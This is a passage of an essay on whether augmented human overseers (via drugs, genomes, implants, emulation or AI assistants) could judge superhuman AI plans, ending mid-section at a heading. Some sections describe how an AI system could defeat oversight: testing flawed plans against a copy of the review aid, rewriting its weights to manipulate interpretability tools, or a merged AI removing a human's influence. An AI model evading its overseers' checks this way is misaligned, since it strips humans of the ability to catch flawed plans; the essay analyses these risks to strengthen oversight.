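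Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the popular idea that ability stops mattering for creativity above some level and found little consistent support for it. Several of the supporting studies were small, and their estimates of that level differed. In the general population, though, the correlation between ability and creative achievement is only about 0.16, based mostly on questionnaires in which people list their own achievements.

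These findings support augmenting researchers more than augmenting judges. Patents and publications record a scientist's successes but not the times she was wrongly convinced. A scientist who is wrong about nine ideas out of ten may still win a prize for the tenth, but an overseer who wrongly approved nine plans out of ten would be a disaster. The studies also compare people who differ naturally, and someone with a high score at 12 may have had other advantages that no drug or implant would supply.

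The balance between the precocious children's mathematical and verbal scores helped to predict which field they entered, though their overall scores did not determine it. Those stronger in mathematics tended towards engineering, science degrees and patents, and those stronger in language towards books and journalism. An augmentation that raised one ability more than another might therefore change what people want to do with their lives, as well as how well they do it.

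### Ordinary human motives

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect augmented people to want anything inhuman. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, they argue that such people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everybody else, whereas an AI's thinking and motives differ greatly from a person's even if it has been trained to sound like one. Their claim covers only modest enhancement. The researchers they have in mind would need just enough extra ability to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, and would not have to keep their minds intact while becoming superintelligences themselves.

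An overseer needs more than ordinary human motives, since officials who take bribes or sign whatever the minister wants have those too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any group tasked with creating superintelligence would face this kind of problem. They think it is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Every route to augmentation that meets the first two conditions also raises some doubt about values.

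| Route | Would she still have an ordinary brain? | Could a government pick people with a record of altruism? | Could it go slowly and turn back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes, with altered chemistry for some hours | Yes | Yes |
| Chosen genomes | Yes for small gains, unknown for very large ones | Only after the children have grown up | Slowly, over generations, with no way back for those already born |
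| Gene editing in adults | Probably | Yes | Slowly, but with no way back |
| Implants that add connections | Not entirely | Yes | In part, since surgeons can switch off a device but not undo what the brain has learned |
| Brain emulation | Unknown until it runs | Yes | Yes, by restoring a saved version |
| AI assistance | Yes | Yes | Yes, though habits of thought may stay |

Small genetic gains are the safest. If parents choose the best of ten embryos and gain seven IQ points, they might have had the same child anyway, so there is no reason to expect unusual values. The risk grows as genomes move further from any that a living person has carried, because the variants that raise intelligence may also affect temperament in ways nobody has seen. A government can't tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic, but it could wait 25 years and recruit only the engineered adults who had turned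 out honest and kind. By then their neighbours and colleagues would know a good deal about them.

Drugs can change what people want as well as how well they think. Doctors often treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine in the brain. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010), a study of 3,090 patients, found compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or eating in about 17 per cent of those taking these drugs and 7 per cent of the rest. Those rates don't apply to a healthy overseer on a stimulant, who would be taking a different drug for a different reason. But stimulants also act on dopamine, and a drug that makes dull work feel rewarding has already changed her preferences a little.

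Emulation carries the greatest risk of value drift, in which the augmented person stops caring about the same things, because the brain structures that influence what people want are harder to model than the cortex. The makers of an emulation could restore an earlier version, but they would first have to notice the change.

Value drift may also be hard to tell from learning. People change their values when they understand more, often for good reasons, and Benson-Tilsen argues that values depend on understanding. Suppose the augmented economist comes to care as much about people who will be born in 2150 as about people alive now, and rejects a reform that most voters want. She may be right, but the government appointed her to judge on the voters' behalf and has no way to tell whether the augmentation gave her a moral insight or a new bias.

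### Would a cleverer world be safer?

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on people's intuitions about such changes. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad, and that decreasing it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is best. Without an explanation, the objection probably reflects a preference for the status quo. Benson-Tilsen's short argument for human intelligence amplification applies this test to the risk from AI.

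The test is persuasive for a single overseer. Nobody thinks the economist would judge better with ten fewer IQ points, so it's hard to see why ten more would hurt. The test is less persuasive for humanity as a whole, because if people had always been less intelligent, they would have no AI systems to oversee. Benson-Tilsen could reply that becoming less intelligent now, when the technology already exists, would leave people worse at controlling it. That is probably true, but then the best level of intelligence depends on which dangerous things people have already built.

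In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every way he can think of that amplification might increase the risk from AGI. He doesn't believe all of them as stated, but some give him "real pause". He assumes that the method is open to everybody, since restricting it seems to him both impractical and ethically fraught. One item on the list is a direct reply to the reversal test. Laws, courts and social pressure have adapted to the present range of human ability, and might be bad at detecting lies or overconfidence in people who are much cleverer.

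His main worry is that amplification would speed up AI research more than regulation, because it would help most where progress depends on difficult ideas. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up proven methods with large data centres, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ideas and may need only ordinary computers. Blue work would gain the most from extra intelligence and is the hardest to regulate. Regulation depends more on explaining, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds. If AGI were 20 years away and effective regulation 15, amplification that doubled the speed of research but made regulation only 10 per cent faster would bring AGI in 10 years and regulation in nearly 14.

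He also suspects that alignment research would benefit less than AI development would. Alignment researchers can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet. Their insights often rule out approaches without suggesting new ones, and newcomers have to learn the known constraints before they can contribute, so the work is hard to divide among many people. Alignment research also requires patience, humility and a steady mind, which IQ tests measure poorly. AI developers can use large numbers of moderately clever people and have the money to attract them.

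*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives his arguments on the other side. More intelligent developers might see the danger of AGI sooner, as someone familiar with exponential growth sees the danger in the first thousand cases of a new disease. Developers can now dismiss their critics as not understanding the technology, but that would be harder if many people who were obviously cleverer and better informed told them to stop. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would also be less reason to gamble on AGI to do it.

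A reader of the second essay doubted that intelligence produces this kind of wisdom. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 (later reduced to 6 or 7 million) and said that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and guessed that the answer would still favour amplification, along with efforts to improve other traits, for example through better parenting. The objection assumes that clever people who ignore the risk have judged badly, but some of them have considered the arguments and disagree. Even so, the small number working on the risk is some evidence against the claim that more intelligent people would recognise the danger by themselves.

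A government that augmented only a dozen overseers would not add anyone to the AI companies' staff, but it could not expect to keep the method to itself. An implant that helped the economist find flaws in a 400-measure reform would probably also help an engineer find flaws in a training method, and the engineer's employer could pay more for it.

### Better morals as well as better minds

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2008) argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* that greater intelligence without better morals would be dangerous. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same degree, and science keeps making it easier to harm very large numbers of people at once. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and increase the number of people able to misuse it. They concluded that moral enhancement, such as strengthening altruism and the sense of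 justice by biological means, should accompany cognitive enhancement.

Suppose that building a terrible weapon requires an IQ of 160, that 1,000 people could do it, and that one person in 10,000 would want to. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 would want to. If everyone gained 15 points and IQ followed the bell curve, about 43 times as many people would pass 160, and about four of them would want to build the weapon. More people would also be able to stop them, but the defenders would have to succeed every time.

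Benson-Tilsen starts from the same asymmetry and reaches the opposite conclusion. Good outcomes are harder to bring about than bad ones, so they need more ideas, and extra intelligence should therefore help good projects more. For example, an untrained person with a knife can already hurt a patient but needs knowledge to heal one. Which conclusion is right depends on whether people can already do the harm in question. If they can, as with nuclear weapons, new ideas mostly help to prevent it. But if they can't yet, as Benson-Tilsen believes is the case with AGI, extra intelligence may make the harm possible before anyone has found a remedy.

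Elizabeth Fenton replied in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that Persson and Savulescu had overstated the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalued its benefits. She argued that moral enhancement requires scientific progress, which cognitively enhanced scientists could speed up, so delaying cognitive enhancement might also delay moral enhancement. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris objected that people become better mainly by reasoning about what they ought to do, and that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would take away their freedom.

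There is some evidence that reasoning ability improves conduct, though perhaps not motives. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had groups play a game in which each player gains by cheating once but everyone does better by cooperating over many rounds. Groups with higher intelligence scores came to cooperate almost always, while cooperation declined in the other groups. When the game was likely to end soon, the difference disappeared. The more intelligent players seem to have cooperated because they understood that cheating would hurt them later, and that motive gives them no reason to be honest when nobody will find out.

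Benson-Tilsen lists the same worry, giving the example of a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. In the first essay he answers that wisdom and judgement are also difficult mental tasks, so intelligence should improve them. He may be partly right, since abler people were less prone to some of the biases that Mandel and colleagues measured. But self-serving bias, the one most likely to corrupt an official, did not vary significantly with ability.

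There is no reliable moral enhancement to give the economist along with the cognitive one. The hormone oxytocin made people more trusting in an early experiment but has often failed to do so in later ones, and an overseer needs to be less trusting anyway. If an effective treatment existed, somebody would have to decide which morals to strengthen. A government could use it to make its overseer more loyal, or more willing to accept hardship imposed on other people, and then call her approval independent.

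### When only a few can judge

Suppose that eventually only twelve people in the country can follow the AI system's plans. If one of them rejects a reform, the ministers can't tell whether she did so because it is dangerous or because it would hurt her friends. She might not know herself, since people can overlook their own motives. The twelve would in effect decide which of the AI system's proposals were adopted, although nobody had elected them.

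Benson-Tilsen warns that an early cohort of amplified people might also form a tightly knit community whose members share errors and check one another less. Society might trust them too much, and they might persuade it to let them build AGI. The panel of five reviewers described earlier missed only about 3 per cent of flawed plans because its members judged independently. If all five made the same judgement on half of the plans, they would miss about 27 per cent.

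The choice of people to enhance could make matters worse. Benson-Tilsen warns that the first people to use a controversial technology may be unusually reckless or overconfident, and that public hostility might then make them more antisocial. Yudkowsky and Soares would guard against this by choosing altruistic people and enhancing them slowly, but that safeguard depends on who does the choosing. A ruling party, for example, would be tempted to choose mainly its own supporters and call them altruistic.

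Benson-Tilsen's remedy is to make augmentation widely available. He argues that a minority with sole access to a powerful technology may use it to escape the rules that everyone else lives by, whereas a technology open to all also strengthens the majority that enforces those rules. With thousands of augmented people in rival parties, universities and newspapers, the economist would have critics who could understand her verdict. But some of these augmented people would take jobs at the companies that build the systems she oversees.

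## Does augmentation only move the trust to the augmenting technology?

When an augmented economist rules on a tax reform that no unaided person can follow, her government has to trust the drug, genome, implant or AI assistant that made the ruling possible. Some aids leave the government better off, but with others it has only replaced a plan it can't judge with a technology it can't judge. The difference depends mostly on whether the aid tends to fail when a plan is flawed.

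### The objection, step by step

1. The economist cannot judge the plan without the aid.
2. With the aid, she reaches a verdict.
3. To find out whether the verdict is right, she must either judge the plan without the aid or rely on the aid.
4. So she has to rely on the aid, and her verdict deserves no more trust than the aid does.
5. Trusting the aid is no easier than trusting the system that wrote the plan.
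6. Augmentation therefore moves the trust somewhere else and leaves the evaluation problem unsolved.

Step 1 is true of any superhuman plan, and step 2 is only the claim that the aid does something. Step 3 has an exception, because an aid that the economist doesn't trust can still help her find faults. An assistant might point out that measures 12 and 340 cancel each other out, and she may see the clash for herself when she looks at them together. She then rejects the package on grounds she has checked, however the assistant found them. To approve the package, she has to believe that none of the 79,800 pairs contains a problem. An assistant she doesn't trust can't give her good reason to believe that, because she depends on it having searched properly.

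Step 5 is the weakest. People often test an instrument on things they can check before trusting it on things they can't. In 1609 Galileo showed Venetian senators ships through his telescope, and the senators could confirm them later with the naked eye, but they could not confirm the moons of Jupiter that way. Some of his critics accepted what the telescope showed on earth but doubted what it showed in the sky, and the economist's critics could make the same complaint about an aid that had been shown to work only on ordinary reforms. But the senators were still much better off than if they had taken Galileo's word about Jupiter.

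Three properties can make an aid easier to trust than the plan it helps to judge. First, the aid may be simpler. A program that checks formal proofs can be a few hundred lines long, so a careful programmer can read all of it, even if the proofs it checks run to millions of lines. This kind of check isn't available for a plan like a tax reform, which has no formal proof. Second, the aid may have existed before the plan did, so nobody could have adapted it to let this plan through. Third, someone other than the plan's author may have made the aid.

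Finishing the aid before the AI system that writes the plans gives little protection if the system can practise against the aid. Suppose the aid catches 70 per cent of flawed plans and the system can test its drafts on a copy. If it writes ten versions of a flawed plan, each different enough to count as an independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. The same thing would happen without any intent to deceive if a developer told the system to keep revising until the aid raised no objections. A government would therefore have to keep the system from getting access to the aid, as well as finishing the aid first.

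The objection also applies to unaided human judgment. An economist judging an ordinary budget relies on her brain, and she has no second brain to check it with. She trusts it because it has been right about many things she could verify, and because nobody designed it to approve this budget. If relying on something unverified made a verdict worthless, every human verdict would be worthless.

Teaching has the same problem, because a pupil relies on her teacher. She is better placed than the user of an implant, since a teacher offers reasons that she can question, compare with another teacher's or test by looking for a counterexample. But a course can mislead her even if every statement in it is true. If the AI system that wrote the reform also wrote the syllabus, it could leave out the one concept that would expose the reform's flaw, and she would have no way to know that the concept was missing.

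### What she would have to trust on each route

| Route | What she must trust | Who can influence it | Can she inspect it? | Could it fail on the plans that are flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | The choice of concepts and examples | Teachers, authors, any AI system that writes the course | Mostly, one step at a time | Yes, if the plan's author shapes the course |
| Drugs and brain stimulation | The trials, the manufacturer, her own sense of how well she is thinking | Manufacturers and doctors | She can have a pill analysed, but can't observe its effect on her judgement | Only indirectly, if it makes her overconfident about hard plans |
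| Chosen genomes | Genetic scores, and combinations of variants that nobody has carried before | Parents and clinics, decades earlier | Laboratories can read the genome but not predict the mind | Hard to arrange, though people with similar genomes may share blind spots |
| Brain emulation | The scan, the simulation and whoever runs the computer | Anyone with control of the computer | Engineers can read every number without knowing what it means | Yes, if an operator alters the copies or keeps only the agreeable ones |
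| BCI with read access only | The decoder's interpretation of her signals | The maker, and anyone who updates the software | Only by comparing the output with what she meant | Yes, if it turns unusual objections into common remarks |
| BCI with write access | The decoder and the stimulation | The maker, anyone who updates the software, any AI system connected to it | Hardly at all, because she may take its effects for her own thoughts | Yes, and this is the most direct way |
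| AI assistance | The model's training and its selection of what to show her | The developer, and anyone who writes what the model reads | She sees the output but not how the model produced it | Yes, especially if it resembles the plan's author |

Drugs and genomes do well in the last column because their effects don't depend on the plan. An AI system could exploit the economist's overconfidence, but it couldn't make her pill stronger when it submits a flawed reform. For the same reason, a pill can't check the plan for her. An aid that finds dangerous interactions among the 400 measures has to process those measures, which gives the system that wrote them some influence over the aid.

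That influence can reach tools that look inside the AI system as well as those that only read its plans. niplav describes a user who inspects a neural network with interpretability tools, which translate its internal workings into something people can understand. If the network knows enough about the tools and human psychology, it could change its own weights so that the tools display something that manipulates her, even if nothing is connected to her brain. The scenario is speculative because it requires a system that can rewrite itself with precision, but it shows why inspecting a system's internals does not fully answer the objection.

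### One record, three very different aids

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the last column of the table. Suppose that 100 plans arrive and 10 are flawed. When the aid is sound, the economist catches 70 per cent of flawed plans. When it is compromised, through a fault or through tampering, she catches 5 per cent. (This is worse than the 10 per cent assumed earlier for an unaided overseer, because she relies on the aid and stops looking for herself.) If *s* is the share of flawed plans on which the aid is sound, the number of flawed plans she approves is

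10 × (0.3 × s + 0.95 × (1 − s))

If the aid is sound 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the plan is flawed, she approves 3.65 flawed plans on average. If it is sound only half the time when a plan is flawed, she approves 6.25. The second case is a correlated failure, because the aid fails more often on flawed plans.

| How the aid fails | Sound on the 90 good plans | Sound on the 10 flawed plans | Sound overall | Flawed plans approved |
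|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 81 | 9 | 90% | 3.65 |
| More often on flawed plans | 85 | 5 | 90% | 6.25 |
| Only on flawed plans | 90 | 0 | 90% | 9.5 |

All three aids are sound on 90 plans in 100, so an auditor who knew only that figure would rate them equally. But the last one is slightly worse than no aid, since the unaided economist would have approved 9 flawed plans. For a better economist, who could catch half of the flawed plans unaided, an aid would have to be sound on at least 69 per cent of them to help.

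An AI assistant's failures can be correlated with a plan's flaws even without sabotage. Flawed plans are often unusual, and an assistant is most likely to go wrong on cases unlike those in its training. If one developer trained both the assistant and the plan's author on much the same data, both may overlook the same consideration, such as what happens to villages when young workers leave. A plan might also be flawed because its author searched for one that reviewers would accept.

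A second aid, with a veto of its own, helps more if its failures are independent. In the case where each aid is sound on half of the flawed plans, 3.9 flawed plans get past both aids if they fail independently, and 5.0 do if the aids come from one developer and are always compromised together. These figures assume that two sound aids miss the same flaws no more often than chance would predict. That assumption is generous, because AI models often make the same mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found when they compared two models with people.

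### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had rigged a compiler to fail only where it would do the most harm. A compiler translates the source code people write into the binary instructions a machine runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version translates the next.

Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, combined three ideas. One was a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code, including any amount of extra material. Another was that a compiler can retain something after it has been removed from the compiler's source code. To make the compiler recognise a new symbol for a special character, he first had to write that character's number, 11, into the source. After compiling this version, he could delete the number, because the new binary supplied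 it every time it compiled the compiler's source.

Finally, Thompson used the same trick for something harmful. He changed the compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the Unix program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler translated a compiler. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and restored the clean source. From then on, every compiler built with that binary would contain both changes, but no source code would show them.

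He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a person who relies on untrusted tools to process it. He could have attacked other tools in the same way, and he thought that flaws would be harder to detect the closer they were to the hardware. He credited the idea to an Air Force report on the security of an earlier operating system.

The economist's government would face a similar problem if developers used an AI system to write or train her aid. Experts could read every line of the aid's program and find nothing wrong. A neural network is harder to check than a compiler, because its behaviour comes mostly from millions or billions of learned numbers that its source code reveals little about. Thompson's compiler also translated every ordinary program correctly, so testing it on such programs would have given a programmer no reason for suspicion. His compiler belongs in the bottom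 row of the table above. But his lecture shows only that such a tool is possible. He rigged his compiler deliberately and knew in advance which program he wanted to attack, whereas somebody rigging an aid would need a way for it to recognise which plans to target.

Thompson's subtitle suggests that trust in the people who wrote the software might matter more than any statement that it is clean. That is a reason to care who makes an overseer's aid, but programmers have since found a partial technical remedy, which David A. Wheeler described in a doctoral dissertation. The programmer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second compiler from a different maker, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the source accurately describes the suspect binary, the final output should match that binary exactly. The second compiler can have faults of its own, as long as it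 doesn't contain the same trick.

The same idea supports giving the economist aids from rival makers, but comparing their answers would be much less conclusive. Wheeler's procedure produces identical binaries if both compilers are honest, whereas two honest aids may well disagree about a tax reform, and two dishonest or mistaken ones may agree. Retraining the aid from its published data wouldn't settle the matter either, because two training runs seldom produce identical networks.

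### An AI between the overseer and her own words

Brain implants raise the problem in a sharper form, because an AI system may help to decide what the overseer has said. A copilot in a BCI does this by guessing the user's goal and completing the action. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested two of them with three healthy people and one man paralysed from the waist down, and published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. (They are not connected with the Lee who wrote about measuring AI performance.)

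The participants wore caps of electrodes, and a decoder had to distinguish only four attempted actions, such as moving the left or right leg. It converted these into movements of a cursor, which the participants steered towards one of eight targets around a central point. The copilot, a neural network trained in simulation, took in the cursor's position and movement, estimated how likely the user was to want each target, and continuously pulled the cursor towards the likelier ones.

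With this help, the paralysed man's performance improved almost fourfold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. In the early version of the study, the healthy participants improved about 2.3-fold. Most of the benefit came after the cursor reached the target. The median time needed to settle on a small target fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, while the time to reach targets didn't fall significantly. In another task, the participants guided a robotic arm that automatically picked up a block when it came within an inch and put it down near a marked spot. The paralysed man moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he couldn't complete without the copilot, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

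These results are good news for people with paralysis. The participants could see at once whether the cursor had gone where they wanted, and the cursor copilot had a complete list of nine possible goals, including the centre. Lee and colleagues point out that when a task has no such structure, as in free drawing, their system works like an ordinary interface. They also warn that sharing control with an AI may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

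An economist's opinions don't come from a list of nine. A copilot that helped her express them would favour likely remarks, as the language models in speech implants do, and it could overrule fairly strong evidence of an objection. Suppose her brain signals favour "this is dangerous" over "this is fine" by three to one, but she has found 95 of the last 100 passages fine. If the copilot combines the two by Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of "dangerous" are 3 × 5/95, or about 0.16, so it would put the probability that she meant "fine" at 86 per cent. That would be a reasonable guess on average, but it would be mistaken mainly when there was a real problem with the passage.

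If the verdict is simple, the economist can bypass the device by reading the final wording on paper and signing it by hand. That doesn't help if the copilot has already shaped the notes she based her opinion on.

An adaptive copilot would also lose the advantage of having been finished before the plan existed. As it adjusts to its user, it may get better at something easy to measure, such as how quickly she accepts its suggestions, while serving her real goals less well. Nagarajan calls this danger neuroadaptive overfitting. If the economist accepts reassuring completions faster than alarming ones, for example, the copilot might gradually offer her more reassurance. A single careful test could reveal that a fixed copilot is too assertive, but an adaptive one could pass the test and later drift enough to fail it.

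Nagarajan proposes a supervisory layer that chooses how much help to give. When the evidence is clear and little is at stake, the AI acts quickly. When it is uncertain, the AI shows alternatives or asks for a light confirmation, and when an error could do serious harm, it asks for explicit confirmation or hands control back. An overseer's device should presumably do the last of these most of the time, which would lose much of the speed that justified the implant. The layer has to estimate what is at stake in each passage, and with a superhuman plan nobody knows which passages could lead to serious harm. Nagarajan proposes testing the scheme but reports no trial of it.

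A formal safety certificate for a decoder can remain valid while an attack makes the decoder less accurate, which would mislead an inspector. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, examined a type of certificate which guarantees that a disturbance of size *ε* in the input moves the decoder's output by at most *L* × *ε*, where *L* is a fixed number. Bindra attacked a decoder of scalp recordings with small, carefully chosen disturbances. Its accuracy fell by 25.7 per cent, yet the certificate remained valid for all nine people whose recordings he used.

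The certificate was mathematically correct, but its limit was loose enough to let the output change from one answer to another. The attack was deliberate, and ordinary electrical noise would be unlikely to do as much damage. But an overseer's device might attract attackers, and a government that checked only whether the device was certified would learn little about whether it worked.

### Write access

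A device that can change brain activity gives whoever controls it a way to influence the overseer without persuading her. niplav argues that people have some defences against manipulation through speech and text, because their ancestors had to deal with manipulative people, but that nothing similar prepared the brain for manipulation at the level of nerve cells. An AI system with write access and its own aims might use the person connected to it. niplav doubts that restricting the system to a few brain regions would be enough, because the brain doesn't consist of neatly separate modules. The restriction would also make the device less useful.

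Existing devices are far from able to implant an opinion about wages, but an overseer's verdict can also depend on her mood or confidence. If stimulation made the economist slightly calmer or more certain, she might approve packages she would otherwise have sent back, and the arguments she gave would still be her own. If this effect varied with the source of the package, it would produce a correlated failure like the one in the model.

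An overseer might not notice if a brain-computer interface (BCI) misinterpreted her brain signals. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that BCIs deprive their users of the feedback that other tools provide. Somebody who types a wrong word sees it on the screen, but a BCI user can't see how a model has interpreted her brain signals, and the model may act on them within milliseconds. People can also be good at explaining choices they didn't make. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other one. The participants noticed only a minority of the swaps, and often gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected.

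A limited version of this doesn't require surgery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite headbands already on sale that monitor brain activity during sleep and play sounds to change it. Their effects are presumably mild, and they are easy to take off. Implants are harder to remove, and the researchers add that long use might alter the brain, making the user more dependent on the system or more open to its influence.

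Read access is safer, but an AI system could still use it to learn about the overseer. Suppose recordings show the economist growing uneasy at page 300 of every package that changes pensions. If the developer uses those recordings to train the system that writes the packages, the next one may change pensions without making her uneasy. That might be a real improvement, or the system might have hidden the same flaw better. Removing the sensitive part of the data is also difficult. Bindra found that the internal features of a model trained for another purpose could still be used to identify the person they came from 48.1 per cent of the time, against 6.7 per cent by chance.

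A government could therefore forbid any connection between the overseer's implant and the system whose plans she judges. That would remove the most direct route for manipulation, but also most of the benefit that enthusiasts for merging with AI hope for. niplav adds that a merged system with its own aims would have a reason to remove the human's influence if she had any power to interfere. Merging therefore helps only if the system's aims were already acceptable, and the overseer was supposed to find out whether they were.

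### Is the aid part of her mind?

Someone might reply that a tool an overseer uses all day is part of her mind, and that people don't have to verify their own minds before thinking with them. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known case that minds can include tools. It starts with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to turn it takes about 0.3 seconds, and players use the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would accept that the implant does some of the player's thinking. If so, they argue, the button does too, because the only difference is which side of the skull it is on.

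Clark and Chalmers extended the argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address and walks there too. They concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory.

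The thesis remains controversial. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* distinguishes it from the view that tools support thinking without being part of the mind, and reports that its supporters disagree about what makes a tool count. Even if the thesis is right, a tool can be part of someone's mind and still be wrong. Otto's double, Twin Otto, is physically the same as him except that he once copied the address wrongly, so his notebook gives 51st Street. On Clark and Chalmers's account, this notebook is part of Twin Otto's mind just as Otto's is part of his, so Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street. He goes there and doesn't find it.

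Clark and Chalmers's conditions for counting a tool as part of the mind make the problem worse for an overseer. In their example, Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and accepts what is written in it without question. An economist who accepted her assistant's reports without question would meet the last of these conditions, but she would no longer be overseeing the assistant.

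Other versions of the conditions require the tool to be trustworthy. *Enacting Media*, for example, lists reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. This doesn't rescue the reply, because somebody would have to establish that the tool deserves the overseer's trust before counting it as part of her mind, and the objection was that nobody could. If the condition is only that she trusts the tool, she may trust a bad one. Under either condition, counting the tool as part of her mind doesn't make it more accurate.

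Generative AI fits the story of Otto less well than a notebook does. Clark and Chalmers thought it relevant that Otto had once consciously accepted everything in his notebook, which is why he had written it down. The economist has never seen most of what her assistant will tell her. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined the word "midtended" for cases in which an idea comes partly from the person's intentions and partly from the AI system's output. If the economist starts an objection and the assistant finishes it, she may adopt one she would not have thought of, or abandon a stronger one.

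Clark himself welcomed such partnerships in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that humans naturally build thinking systems out of brains and other resources. The history of writing and arithmetic supports him. But people had centuries to learn when written records and calculations could mislead them, and an economist has had far less time to learn this about generative AI.

The classification does affect how others should treat her. If an aid is part of her mind, secretly altering it is more like drugging her than tampering with her computer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an Australian woman with epilepsy who had an implant that warned her of seizures. When its maker collapsed, surgeons removed it, and she described the loss as having a part of herself taken away. A maker that can cause such a loss should owe the user more than an ordinary seller does.

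### What the makers would owe her

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that the makers of AI for neural devices should have duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who also hold power over people unable to check their work. A duty of loyalty would forbid a maker from putting its profits or anyone else's interests above the user's, and require it to disclose conflicts of interest. A duty of care would require thorough testing and monitoring, and respect for the user's ability to decide for herself. A duty of confidentiality would limit what information the maker collects and shares.

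Disclosure of conflicts of interest would be the most immediately useful measure for an overseer. OpenAI partly funds Merge Labs, and Elon Musk runs both Neuralink and a company that develops AI models. If the economist used an implant from either company to judge plans written by the associated developer's AI, the aid could not be called independent of the plans' author. A government could require this disclosure in its contracts now, without waiting for better implants.

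The proposal also includes a technical safeguard, a guardian model that would supervise the AI in the device. The guardian would prevent the device from acting on brain signals that precede a conscious decision. It would also check periodically that the device's interpretations matched what the user went on to do, and trigger a recalibration when they didn't. This check could work well for a robotic arm, because the user soon shows whether she wanted the cup it reached for. An economist's later actions reveal much less about whether the device interpreted her doubts correctly, particularly if it had already talked her out of them. She would also have to trust the guardian, though it could still be worth having if it were much simpler than the device and came from a different maker.

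Duties to the user differ from duties to the public. A device designed to serve only the economist would help her approve a reform that made her rich. If it detected that she had stopped reading the annexes, confidentiality would prevent it from telling the government, even though the government would have good reason to know.

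## How could anyone test whether an augmented overseer judges better?

A government could test whether an augmentation helps an economist judge plans by giving her plans whose faults the testers already know. She would judge some with the augmentation and some without, and the testers would compare her verdicts. This can show whether the augmentation helps with plans that people already understand, but not directly whether it helps with superhuman plans, because nobody has the right answers for those.

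### Plans with known faults

Testers could plant flaws in sound plans. This avoids two problems with using old reforms whose results are on record: an economist will have read about the famous ones, and a sound reform may have failed because of an oil shock. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) built 1,858 test items this way to see how well AI models judge proposals for machine-learning experiments. A language model took an experiment from a published paper and wrote a second version with one flaw, such as letting a method see the test data in advance. The typical edit changed 2 per cent of a text of about 1,050 words. Automatic checks removed pairs in which the wording gave the flaw away or the change made no difference to the experiment. Testers could do the same with a tax reform, for example by deleting a transitional measure on which two others depend.

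The economist can judge each plan only once, because she would recognise it the second time. Testers would therefore choose at random which plans she judges with the aid, and give a second overseer the opposite assignment so that differences in difficulty between the plans cancel out. They could use a placebo to hide whether she had taken a drug, but she will always know whether she has an AI assistant. Gene editing can't be switched off, so they would have to test her before and after it, and test unedited colleagues at the same times to account for improvement from practice.

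For a fair comparison, the economist without the aid also needs the same time and practice, and she should see whatever the AI system says in favour of its plan. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls for more rigorous baselines of this kind, because it is hard to give useful help to judges who can already see the answer of an AI system they know to be usually right. She should judge plans one at a time, because a real reform doesn't come with a corrected version to compare it with. All the models that Ebadian and colleagues compared did worse, by 4 to 19 percentage points, when they scored a proposal alone than when they saw the sound and flawed versions side by side.

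Unaided experts miss many errors, which leaves room for augmentation to help. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to each of three reports of medical trials and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of the nine on average. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 29 per cent of two-point errors and 55 per cent of four-point errors. An unaided detection rate of 40 per cent is therefore a plausible starting point for the economist.

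### Three scores

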